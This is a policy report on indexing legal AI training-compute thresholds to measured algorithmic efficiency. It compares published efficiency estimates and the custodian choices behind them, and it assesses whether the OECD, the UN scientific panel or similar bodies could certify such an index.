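# International scientific bodies as certifiers of AI progress measurements

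## Why a compute threshold might need an internationally certified index

Some laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. As training methods improve, developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold comes to cover less than its drafters intended. One remedy is to lower the threshold in step with a published index of how much the methods have improved. Governments could each keep their own index, or they could rely on a single figure from an international scientific body, much as climate law takes some of its figures from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

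### Training compute as a legal trigger

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that two models of that year, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers can calculate training compute from the hardware (how many chips ran, for how long and how hard) or from the size of the model and the quantity of training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) prefer the hardware method for regulation and warn that both methods give approximations.

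Erben and colleagues give four reasons for basing a rule on training compute. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts, so regulators can act before the model is in use. Outsiders, such as the firms that rent out the chips, can potentially check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, the rule applies to the best-funded developers and mostly exempts universities and small firms.

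Training compute is a rough proxy for danger. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and the provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A former US executive order used 10^26 FLOP, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report describes useful thresholds as compromises between what should attract scrutiny and what regulators can measure.

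### The efficiency index and the indexed threshold

Algorithmic efficiency rises when researchers find model designs or training procedures that let developers reach a given level of capability with less training compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year.

Even at the low end of that range, a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Suppose a legislature picks 10^26 FLOP because it judges that models trained with that much compute are capable enough to need oversight. If efficiency triples each year, then two years later a developer can build an equally capable model with a ninth of the compute and fall below the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate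 risk".

An efficiency index is a published number for how many times algorithmic efficiency has risen since a base date. Dividing the original threshold by the index gives the indexed threshold:

T(t) = T0 / I(t)

Here T0 is the threshold on the base date, I(t) is the index t years later, and T(t) is the threshold at that time. The index starts at 1. If efficiency grows by the same factor g every year, then I(t) = g^t. For example, if the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency triples each year, the index after two years is 3 × 3 = 9, and the threshold is 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

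| Years since base date | Index | Indexed threshold (FLOP) | Base-date compute equivalent to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

The right-hand column shows the effect of keeping the threshold fixed. By the third year, a developer who uses just under 10^26 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start. A regulator could apply the same rule without changing the threshold by multiplying each new model's compute by the index and comparing the product with T0.

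The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 60-fold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites, the threshold would fall to about 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP after two years, about 400 times lower than at threefold a year.

A falling threshold also catches old models. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the base date was under the threshold then but would be well over it two years later. To address this, Erben and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold might need an extra condition about the date of development. The simplest version would hold each model to the threshold in force when its training began.

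Their larger objection concerns the threshold's purpose, which they think should be to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time. They estimate that the compute behind frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, faster than efficiency does, so a threshold with that purpose should rise. They note aggressive projections in which hundreds of models pass even the fixed 10^25 threshold by 2026, more than a regulator could examine properly. They regard lowering the threshold as a last resort and would rather use other regulatory tools once capabilities spread to cheaper models.

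An indexed threshold aims instead to keep covering models at a fixed level of capability. If a model needed scrutiny because of what it could do, a model that can do the same but was trained with less compute needs it too. A legislature that cares only about the newest and largest systems has little need for an efficiency index, at least while compute grows faster than efficiency. Erben and colleagues accept that even a frontier threshold might have to be lowered if efficiency gains overtook the growth in compute, and they concede that their comparison of the two rates is uncertain. More broadly, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) describes it as still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

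### Estimating, assessing, certifying and legislating

Between a laboratory's measurements and a legal duty lie four separate jobs, which discussions of "the science" behind a threshold easily run together.

Researchers estimate how much efficiency has risen by training models or analysing models that others have trained, and their estimates differ. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales of compute.

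Assessing means reviewing such estimates and reporting what is known, with what confidence, and where experts disagree. A scientifically sound assessment may well produce only a wide range, or show that nobody knows yet, but a developer needs a single number to tell whether a planned model falls under the law.

To certify an index, a body publishes its value under the body's own name and by a stated procedure, so that others can rely on it. The body that does this year after year, maintaining the method and revising the values, is the index's custodian. A custodian has to decide questions that the evidence doesn't settle, such as which tests represent "capability", which older model serves as the baseline, and what happens to past values when someone finds an error. These choices are partly conventions, so two competent custodians could choose differently without either making a mistake.

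A certified index binds nobody until some authority gives it legal force. A parliament can write the index into a statute so that every new value takes effect automatically, or it can keep the right to delay or refuse each change. The EU could make such updates by delegated act, which the Commission may already use to change the AI Act's threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) commends this procedure because it does not need full parliamentary approval.

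Producing estimates, certifying them and setting legal thresholds are different jobs, and being suited to one is poor evidence of being suited to another. A research group that certified its own estimates would be checking its own work. If a scientific panel moved legal thresholds directly, it would be deciding whom to regulate, which is a political choice its members were not picked to make.

### Bodies that might keep the index

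The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries that compiles comparable statistics and policy guidance. The International AI Safety Report, which began with the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), reviews research under a single chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers from many countries. The UN General Assembly appoints the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The IPCC, the usual model for such bodies, reviews climate research for governments, whose delegates approve the summaries line by line with the scientists present.

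As of December 2026, none of the three AI bodies is known to have been given the task of certifying an efficiency index. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the UN panel, calls for an annual report that synthesises existing research and is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It does not mention certified figures. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that AI capabilities are increasing faster than the ability to measure them. Its plans do not mention an index, but the panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so governments could ask it to certify one.

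The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and create a technical body that could propose changes to that threshold. In an urgent case, its director-general could change the threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, would each hold a veto. The treaty would place technical judgement and rule-making in the same institution, but it contains no formula tying the threshold to measured efficiency. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements, including this draft. Four would cap training compute at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the other four do not specify a figure.

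### The case for and against an international custodian

If countries keep separate indexes, their compute thresholds can diverge quickly. Suppose two countries both start at 10^26 FLOP, and one adopts an index that triples each year while the other's rises tenfold. After two years their thresholds are 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP, and a developer whose model falls between them can escape regulation by working in the more lenient country. Erben and colleagues call international coordination essential for preventing this kind of regulatory arbitrage. They also warn that developers may time their disclosures to influence a threshold, a tactic that should work less well against an international custodian with a published method and evidence from many countries. Many governments could not maintain a sound index alone. The UN panel found that few countries have the specialists to evaluate frontier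 models, and that even some rich ones fall short. Governments may also be more willing to accept an index they helped produce. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommended that the UN produce scientific reports with deep involvement from member states, because the IPCC's experience suggests that governments more readily accept conclusions they had a part in.

One objection to a certified index is that there may be no single number to certify. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from a better algorithm depends on how much compute the developer uses, and that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one baseline and none against another. Certification would give such a figure more authority than the evidence supports, and any error would enter the law of every country that relied on it. The index would also miss gains from inference, the running of a finished model.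 Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem, with no further training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime attaches duties to inference. The United States might also reject the index. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, a US official said of the UN panel that Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian governments. By the panel's own figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, so an index without American support would have no legal effect where most of that hardware is.

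## What an efficiency index measures and how far the estimates disagree

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually treat it as the part of capability growth that increased training compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left after accounting for capital and labour. The result depends on which tests and models researchers include and which formula they fit. Central estimates of the yearly fall in compute needed for a given capability range from less than twofold to about 60-fold.

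### How researchers make an estimate

An estimate takes four steps:

1. Researchers choose a yardstick of capability, such as a model's score on a set of exam questions or its accuracy in predicting text.
2. They collect models whose score, release date and training compute they know or can estimate.
3. They fit a line or a formula that relates score, compute and date.
4. They hold the score constant and read off how fast the compute needed to reach it falls.

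Researchers report an efficiency index as a yearly factor or as a halving time, the time it takes for the compute needed to fall by half. A halving time of eight months equals a yearly factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8.

Researchers fit the data in two main ways, described in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI. One is to draw a line through the models that reached the same capability level with less and less compute. This needs few assumptions, but each line is often based on only a handful of models. The other is to fit one statistical formula to all the models, which uses more of the data but can give a badly wrong rate if the formula is wrong.

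### The 2024 estimate and what its interval does to a threshold

Later work usually starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured how well models predict the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They gathered more than 400 models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231, dating from 2012 to 2023.

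They began with a known relationship between a model's size, its training data and its errors:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date, so that a later model counts as if it were larger and trained on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

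Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They round this to about eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14.

That interval matters greatly once a law depends on it. A halving time of h months gives an index of 2^(36/h) after three years. The table shows the effect on a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP.

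| Halving time | Index after three years | Indexed threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 5.9 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 147 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The highest of these thresholds is about 25 times the lowest. The threshold at the slow end would cover neither DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) nor gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP), the middle one would cover only gpt-oss-120B, and the one at the fast end would cover both.

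When the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference later in 2024, Ho and colleagues kept the headline figure of about eight months but widened the interval to between 2 and 22 months. Those limits put the three-year threshold anywhere from 3.8 × 10^20 to 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the researchers doubt the fastest values. The halving time in their preferred version also dropped from 8.4 to 6.1 months, which alone would cut the three-year threshold from 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI adds that another researcher, Parker Whitfill, found a bug in the code, though fixing it changed little. Such revisions are normal in research, but a custodian would have to make them while developers were already relying on the old value.

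The method cannot give reliable rates over short periods, so it offers little support for a yearly index. It also treats all developers at a given date as equally efficient, which they are not. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested the 2024 estimate by experiment. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, a common type of network before the Transformer appeared in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold gain, so a custodian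 could not build an index by multiplying the gains that papers report for individual techniques.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy error level, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate that switching from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the gains the researchers could account for.

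The total estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 paper. For a developer using only 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might be about 20-fold. A yearly rate therefore applies only to a particular amount of compute.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs for a series of ever-larger "mixture of experts" Transformers, which use only part of the network for each word. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the gain stays at twofold as the models get larger.

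These findings come from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate from experiments of up to about 10^18 FLOP to around 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times higher still, and nobody has published a comparable experiment near that scale.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts that the results refute the usual formula, in which capability is efficiency multiplied by compute, but offers another explanation for the pattern. Developers were training ever-larger models, so they may have found techniques that work best at large scale. If their compute stopped growing, they might instead find techniques that suit small training runs. An indexed threshold could similarly change the trend the index is meant to track, because it would reward developers for getting more out of training runs just below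 the threshold.

A later study, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026), supports the slower rates for small models. It uses records from a public contest in which entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed error as quickly as possible. The compute needed has fallen about 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2 (2019). The contest holds the training data constant, but a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises the rate to about 2.2-fold a year.

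### A common scale for capability

Legislators care more about what a model can do than about how well it predicts the next word. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure this more directly. But models often reach the top scores within a few years or even months, so a benchmark that showed differences between models in 2023 may be useless for comparing those of 2026.

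Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, deal with this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both by reference to one benchmark, WinoGrande.

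Epoch AI applies the same method to continuously updated data, rescales the numbers, and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with a score of 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. The index measures capability, and turning it into an efficiency index requires training compute figures and a further calculation.

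For that calculation the Rosetta Stone paper uses

C = k × log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year.

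The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain, and the researchers do not know why the two differ so much. Their full range is 1 to 50. The central estimate rose to ninefold when they looked at the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. They also assumed the gain is the same at every scale because they had too little data to test the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found.

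### The spread in 2026

The fastest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit. Aaron Scher, who wrote it, used models from 2023 to 2025 and a score that averages ten benchmarks. For each capability level, he drew a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. The average rate, using weights he chose by judgement, was nearly 60-fold a year, the top of the range that Barnett cites.

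The lines in the full post disagree widely, with a twofold yearly fall at one level and a fall of about 30,000-fold at another. Each line at the four highest levels has only one or two models on it, so there is least evidence about the advanced systems that a threshold is meant to catch. A commenter argued that the spread shows the method is unreliable, and that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Scher agreed that the exact number deserves little confidence. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

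In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used 809 models and MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, to separate progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of individual developers. Shared progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between their first period, centred on spring 2023, and their last, centred on late 2024. If the gain was steady, this is equivalent to about 3.5-fold a year.

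In the Epoch AI review, Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold efficiency gain per year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He warns that his answer might change from one day to the next. The table applies the central estimates to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP over three years.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Yearly factor | Threshold after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
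| Gundlach | Small models in a training contest | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Types of network, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.83 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro scores, shared progress only | 3.5 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Common scale from 38 benchmarks | 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
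| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI, median | Least compute to reach a given score | 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Least compute to reach a given score | 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The top threshold is more than 50,000 times the bottom one. Part of that gap is error, and part arises because the researchers were measuring different things. More recent work has not closed the gap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research could begin to accelerate itself, and finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the answer and the input on which existing estimates disagree most.

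### Choices a custodian would have to make

Efficiency rises at different speeds for different skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of compute. On four of six tasks, a curve fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. An index based on mathematics would therefore lower the threshold faster than one based on those four tasks. Mertens and colleagues likewise found an 11-fold shared gain on a mathematics test, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro.

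An efficiency estimate depends on the pass mark as well as the test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy mark makes better methods look unimportant, because older models can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard mark, older models might need an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

If gains grow with compute, a custodian has to specify the scale at which the index applies. The obvious choice is a scale near the threshold, where experiments cost the most. The custodian also has to decide whose efficiency counts. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers of smaller models are up to 61 times as efficient as others. Even within a single company, a model near the top of the range uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. They also found that the smallest amount of compute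 needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over about two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included.

A threshold indexed to the average developer's efficiency would be too high to catch the most efficient developers, while one indexed to the most efficient developers would cover many models less capable than the legislature had in mind.

The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, the stage in which developers take a language model already trained to predict text and train it further to follow instructions or reason through problems. This omission has become serious. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks. But developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to establish a reliable trend.

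Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises a related problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. If the custodian counts only the small model's compute, DistilBERT looks more than 30 times as efficient, but training it required the large model. The Rosetta Stone paper leaves distilled models out of its main estimate, whereas Scher's measure of catch-up includes gains from distillation.

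Test scores also rise when a model uses more computation to answer. A commenter on Scher's post notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 50 on the benchmark average with its reasoning mode on and 41 with it off. A custodian would have to fix the amount of computation allowed in the tests. A high limit would count gains that users pay for each time they run the model as improvements in training methods, while a low limit would understate what the model can do in practice.

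Leading companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers either estimate it or leave the model out. Scher left out OpenAI's o1 for this reason. He accepts that o1 may have matched a later model, Grok 3, with less compute, in which case his line for that level of performance would be less steep. His critic expects such gaps to push estimates down more often than up, so outsiders disagree even about the direction of the error.

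### Who makes the estimates, and what science can settle

A small group of researchers produced much of the published work. Anson Ho is the first author of the 2024 estimate and the Rosetta Stone paper, and he wrote the Epoch AI review. Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology is an author of the 2024 estimate, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, and the study by Mertens and colleagues. Scher took his compute figures from Epoch AI, and the UN panel also uses Epoch AI's data. Estimates that agree may therefore share the same errors.

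Some of those involved also have a stake in the result. Google DeepMind, whose models any threshold would probably cover, funded the Rosetta Stone paper and employs two of its authors. Scher is the first author of the draft treaty that would cap training at 10^24 FLOP. None of this shows that the numbers are wrong, but a custodian would need rules on funding and conflicts of interest before adopting them.

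Developers have the best evidence, since they know their own compute and can run experiments at full scale, but their published evidence is much weaker. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed "maybe ~4x/year" in 2025. Anthropic has also estimated the gain from post-training at threefold a year, which Epoch AI describes as an informal estimate given without reasoning.

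More research could settle some of the disagreement. Larger experiments would show whether the gains keep growing with compute, and tests that developers had not seen in advance would show how much of the progress on benchmarks is real. Undisclosed methods are mainly a problem of access, which a legislature could ease by requiring developers to report their compute confidentially. No experiment can show whether mathematics is a better measure than general knowledge, or whether to count the compute used for the larger model in distillation. These choices should depend on the purpose of the law.

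An indexed threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability, which favours measuring the least compute any developer needs to reach that level, including gains from post-training and distillation. Scher's estimate comes closest to this definition, but it also gives the fastest efficiency gains of the published estimates and is among the least certain. A scientific body would therefore have the most difficulty certifying the measure that best fits the law.

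## Collecting comparable data: the OECD's work on AI compute

An efficiency index needs data that companies in many countries hold but seldom publish. Of the bodies that might maintain such an index, the OECD has the longest record of getting governments to collect data using a common definition, and it has been trying to do this for AI compute since 2021. Its figures show where the hardware is, but not how much training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability.

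### The 2023 blueprint

In 2023, the OECD and a group of outside experts reported in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had enough data on its AI compute capacity, or a targeted plan for it. The group wanted to help governments find out how much AI compute they have, how much they need and how they compare with other countries.

AI compute was hard to define from the start. The experts described it as "stacks" of hardware and software that run AI work efficiently, but they found no single unit for measuring the total. Many data centres also do ordinary computing, and few estimates separate the two. When a company in one country rents machines in another, it is unclear which country should count them. Cloud and chip companies hold much of the data and regard some of it as commercially sensitive. Users often had no figures either.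 In the group's survey, which drew 118 complete responses, only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity.

The blueprint includes a chart of the compute used to train well-known models, which the OECD adapted from Sevilla and colleagues (2022), outside researchers who included Anson Ho. The text gives the unit as floating-point operations per second, which measures a machine's speed, not the total computation in a training run. The error matters little in a planning document, but a developer could contest a legal threshold that repeated it.

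Two of the group's three co-chairs came from companies with an interest in the subject, the chip designer Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic, and the third came from the British government. That mix makes sense for advising on national planning, but it would be harder to defend in a body whose figures determine which companies the law covers.

### Counting cloud regions

In October 2025 the OECD published a method for filling part of the gap. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, counts cloud regions, which are geographic areas where a provider runs data centres and rents out computing power.

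The researchers start with nine providers that together receive more than 70% of the world's spending on public cloud services. OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country* lists them as Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, OVH, Hetzner and Exoscale. The researchers use each provider's website and customer interface to record its regions and the types of AI accelerator (a chip specialised for AI work) that customers can rent in each. They then sort the regions by whether those chips suit training advanced models or only running finished ones, and count the regions in each country.

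The results so far come from a smaller 2023 pilot of six providers. The OECD's summary, *The geography of AI compute*, reports that the pilot found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD countries had public cloud compute suitable for training advanced models, and four more had only enough to run them. The other members had no public cloud AI compute.

The method is cheap and easy for others to repeat because all the data is public. It shows which chips are present in a region but not how many, which is its main limitation. It also leaves out private clusters and government facilities, which publish less, so it misses developers that train models in their own data centres.

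The OECD has since automated the work and changed its scope. Its current method note covers seven providers, adding Baidu but leaving out Huawei, OVH and Hetzner. The unit is now the availability zone, a subdivision of a cloud region. Zones with graphics processors (GPUs), the usual chips for AI work, fall into four tiers based on the best GPU they offer. The many zones with no GPUs form a fifth category. A zone with a handful of top-tier chips therefore ranks the same as one with a hundred thousand. The top tier includes chips ranging from Nvidia's A100 to its much faster B300.

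The note advises caution in comparing different versions of the data. That is reasonable for a new statistical series, but an efficiency index has to compare each year with a base date. Whenever its custodian changed the method, it would have to calculate the index with both the old and new methods and link the two series.

### Why hardware counts do not measure efficiency

The hardware method of calculating training compute multiplies four quantities:

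training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × training time

The OECD's data helps with only one of them, because the type of chip indicates its peak speed. Even a complete inventory of the world's chips would not yield an efficiency index. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a third of the compute, efficiency triples but the inventory stays the same. And a country that doubles its stock of chips can train more or larger models without any improvement in methods.

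The blueprint treats algorithms, data and compute as three separate inputs to AI. The OECD has concentrated on compute because governments wanted to plan investment in it. For that purpose, the location of the hardware matters more than how well developers use it.

### The OECD's closest measures of AI progress

The closest thing the OECD has to an efficiency index is a price measure developed by its economists. In *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) combined prices with benchmark scores to measure how the price of using AI changes when adjusted for quality. A June 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, found that this quality-adjusted price fell by nearly 80% for language models between January 2024 and April 2026, equivalent to halving roughly once a year.

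If a legislature mistook this for an efficiency index, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10^25 after three years. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1-fold a year gives a similar result, but only by coincidence. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, when competition cuts profit margins or when engineers find better ways to run a finished model. Some developers train a small model for longer so that it will be cheaper to run, which lowers the price to users but raises the training compute.

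The price index does show that the OECD can produce statistics on a fast-moving market. The number of language models in its data rose from 22 to 453 over those 27 months, and the number of developers from 9 to 47. Its economists had to decide what counts as a distinct model, how to weight the benchmarks and how to handle a model that several providers sell at different prices. The body responsible for an efficiency index would face similar questions.

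The documentation is less exact than a legal index would require. *AIKoD data*, the OECD's note on the underlying database, gives this formula for text models:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price × r

Here r is meant to account for reasoning text that users pay for but do not see. The note defines r as the ratio of the final output to the total output. Taken literally, this definition gives a ratio below one, which makes reasoning models look cheaper even though the hidden text makes them more expensive. The benchmark scores come from outside sources such as the company Artificial Analysis. According to the note, restricted access in some countries, including China, may leave providers there underrepresented.

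A separate OECD team works only on capability. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in beta in June 2025, compare AI with nine groups of human abilities, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision. Each group has a five-level scale, and level 5 means that AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. More than 50 experts helped develop the scales over five years. They placed the AI of the time at levels 2 to 3.

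Human abilities change little over time, so a description of what a skilled person can do should stay useful for longer than a benchmark. But the indicators are too coarse for an index. The levels are ordered by difficulty, but the gaps between them are not measured, so a move from level 3 to level 4 cannot be converted into a ratio of compute. The ratings also describe the general state of the art rather than individual models, and they depend on expert judgement for abilities without good tests.

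The indicators are already out of date. The experts settled the ratings in November 2024, and the OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, according to *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the chapter that explains the method. Early in 2026 the team was still asking outside groups for evidence and called updating a priority for the year. No new ratings appear to have come out by December.

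The most relevant part of the project, still being planned, is a testing programme the OECD wants to create for abilities that existing benchmarks cover badly. It would begin with a workshop in 2026 and development work in 2027. Independent tests that developers had not trained on would help with one of the main weaknesses in efficiency estimates.

The third project, the OECD.AI Index, combines 28 indicators to assess how far member countries have put the OECD's Recommendation on AI into practice. The OECD announced it as the OECD.AI Observatory Index and published it under its current name in February 2026. According to an earlier project page, governments would endorse the methodology and the index would inform a review due in 2024. It was therefore published about two years later than intended, which would be too long a delay for a threshold that needs a new value every year.

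### What is missing for an efficiency index

The OECD lists LinkedIn for jobs, GitHub for software and Preqin for investment among its sources for live AI data, but it lists no source for the training compute of individual models. The table compares the main requirements of an efficiency index with the OECD's closest data.

| Requirement | Nearest OECD data | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model | Types of chip for rent in each cloud zone | FLOP per model, including post-training |
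| Capability scores under fixed conditions | Benchmark scores from outside sources | Its own tests, with a limit on the compute used to answer |
| A fixed level of capability | Five-level Capability Indicators | A numerical scale and current ratings |
| Compute behind distilled models | None | Records of the larger models that developers used |
| Efficiency near the threshold | None | Training experiments at large scale |
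| Models not on public sale | None | Confidential reports from developers |

Some of these gaps would be easier to close than others. The OECD already runs the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, through which developers of advanced AI can report how they manage risks. Governments could ask the OECD to add a confidential question about training compute. But participation is voluntary, and developers with models just below a threshold would have the least reason to answer. National regulators would probably have to require the figures by law and pass them on to the OECD.

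The OECD compiles and compares data, so it would have to either pay a laboratory to run large training experiments or rely on what developers report about their own.

### How the Frascati Manual made a definition stick

The OECD's best-known success with this kind of problem is its standard for measuring spending on research and development (R&D). Governments once defined research differently, so their totals weren't comparable. In 1963 national experts met at Frascati, near Rome, and agreed on the first version of what became the Frascati Manual. The current edition, the seventh, published in 2015, defines R&D as activity that is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

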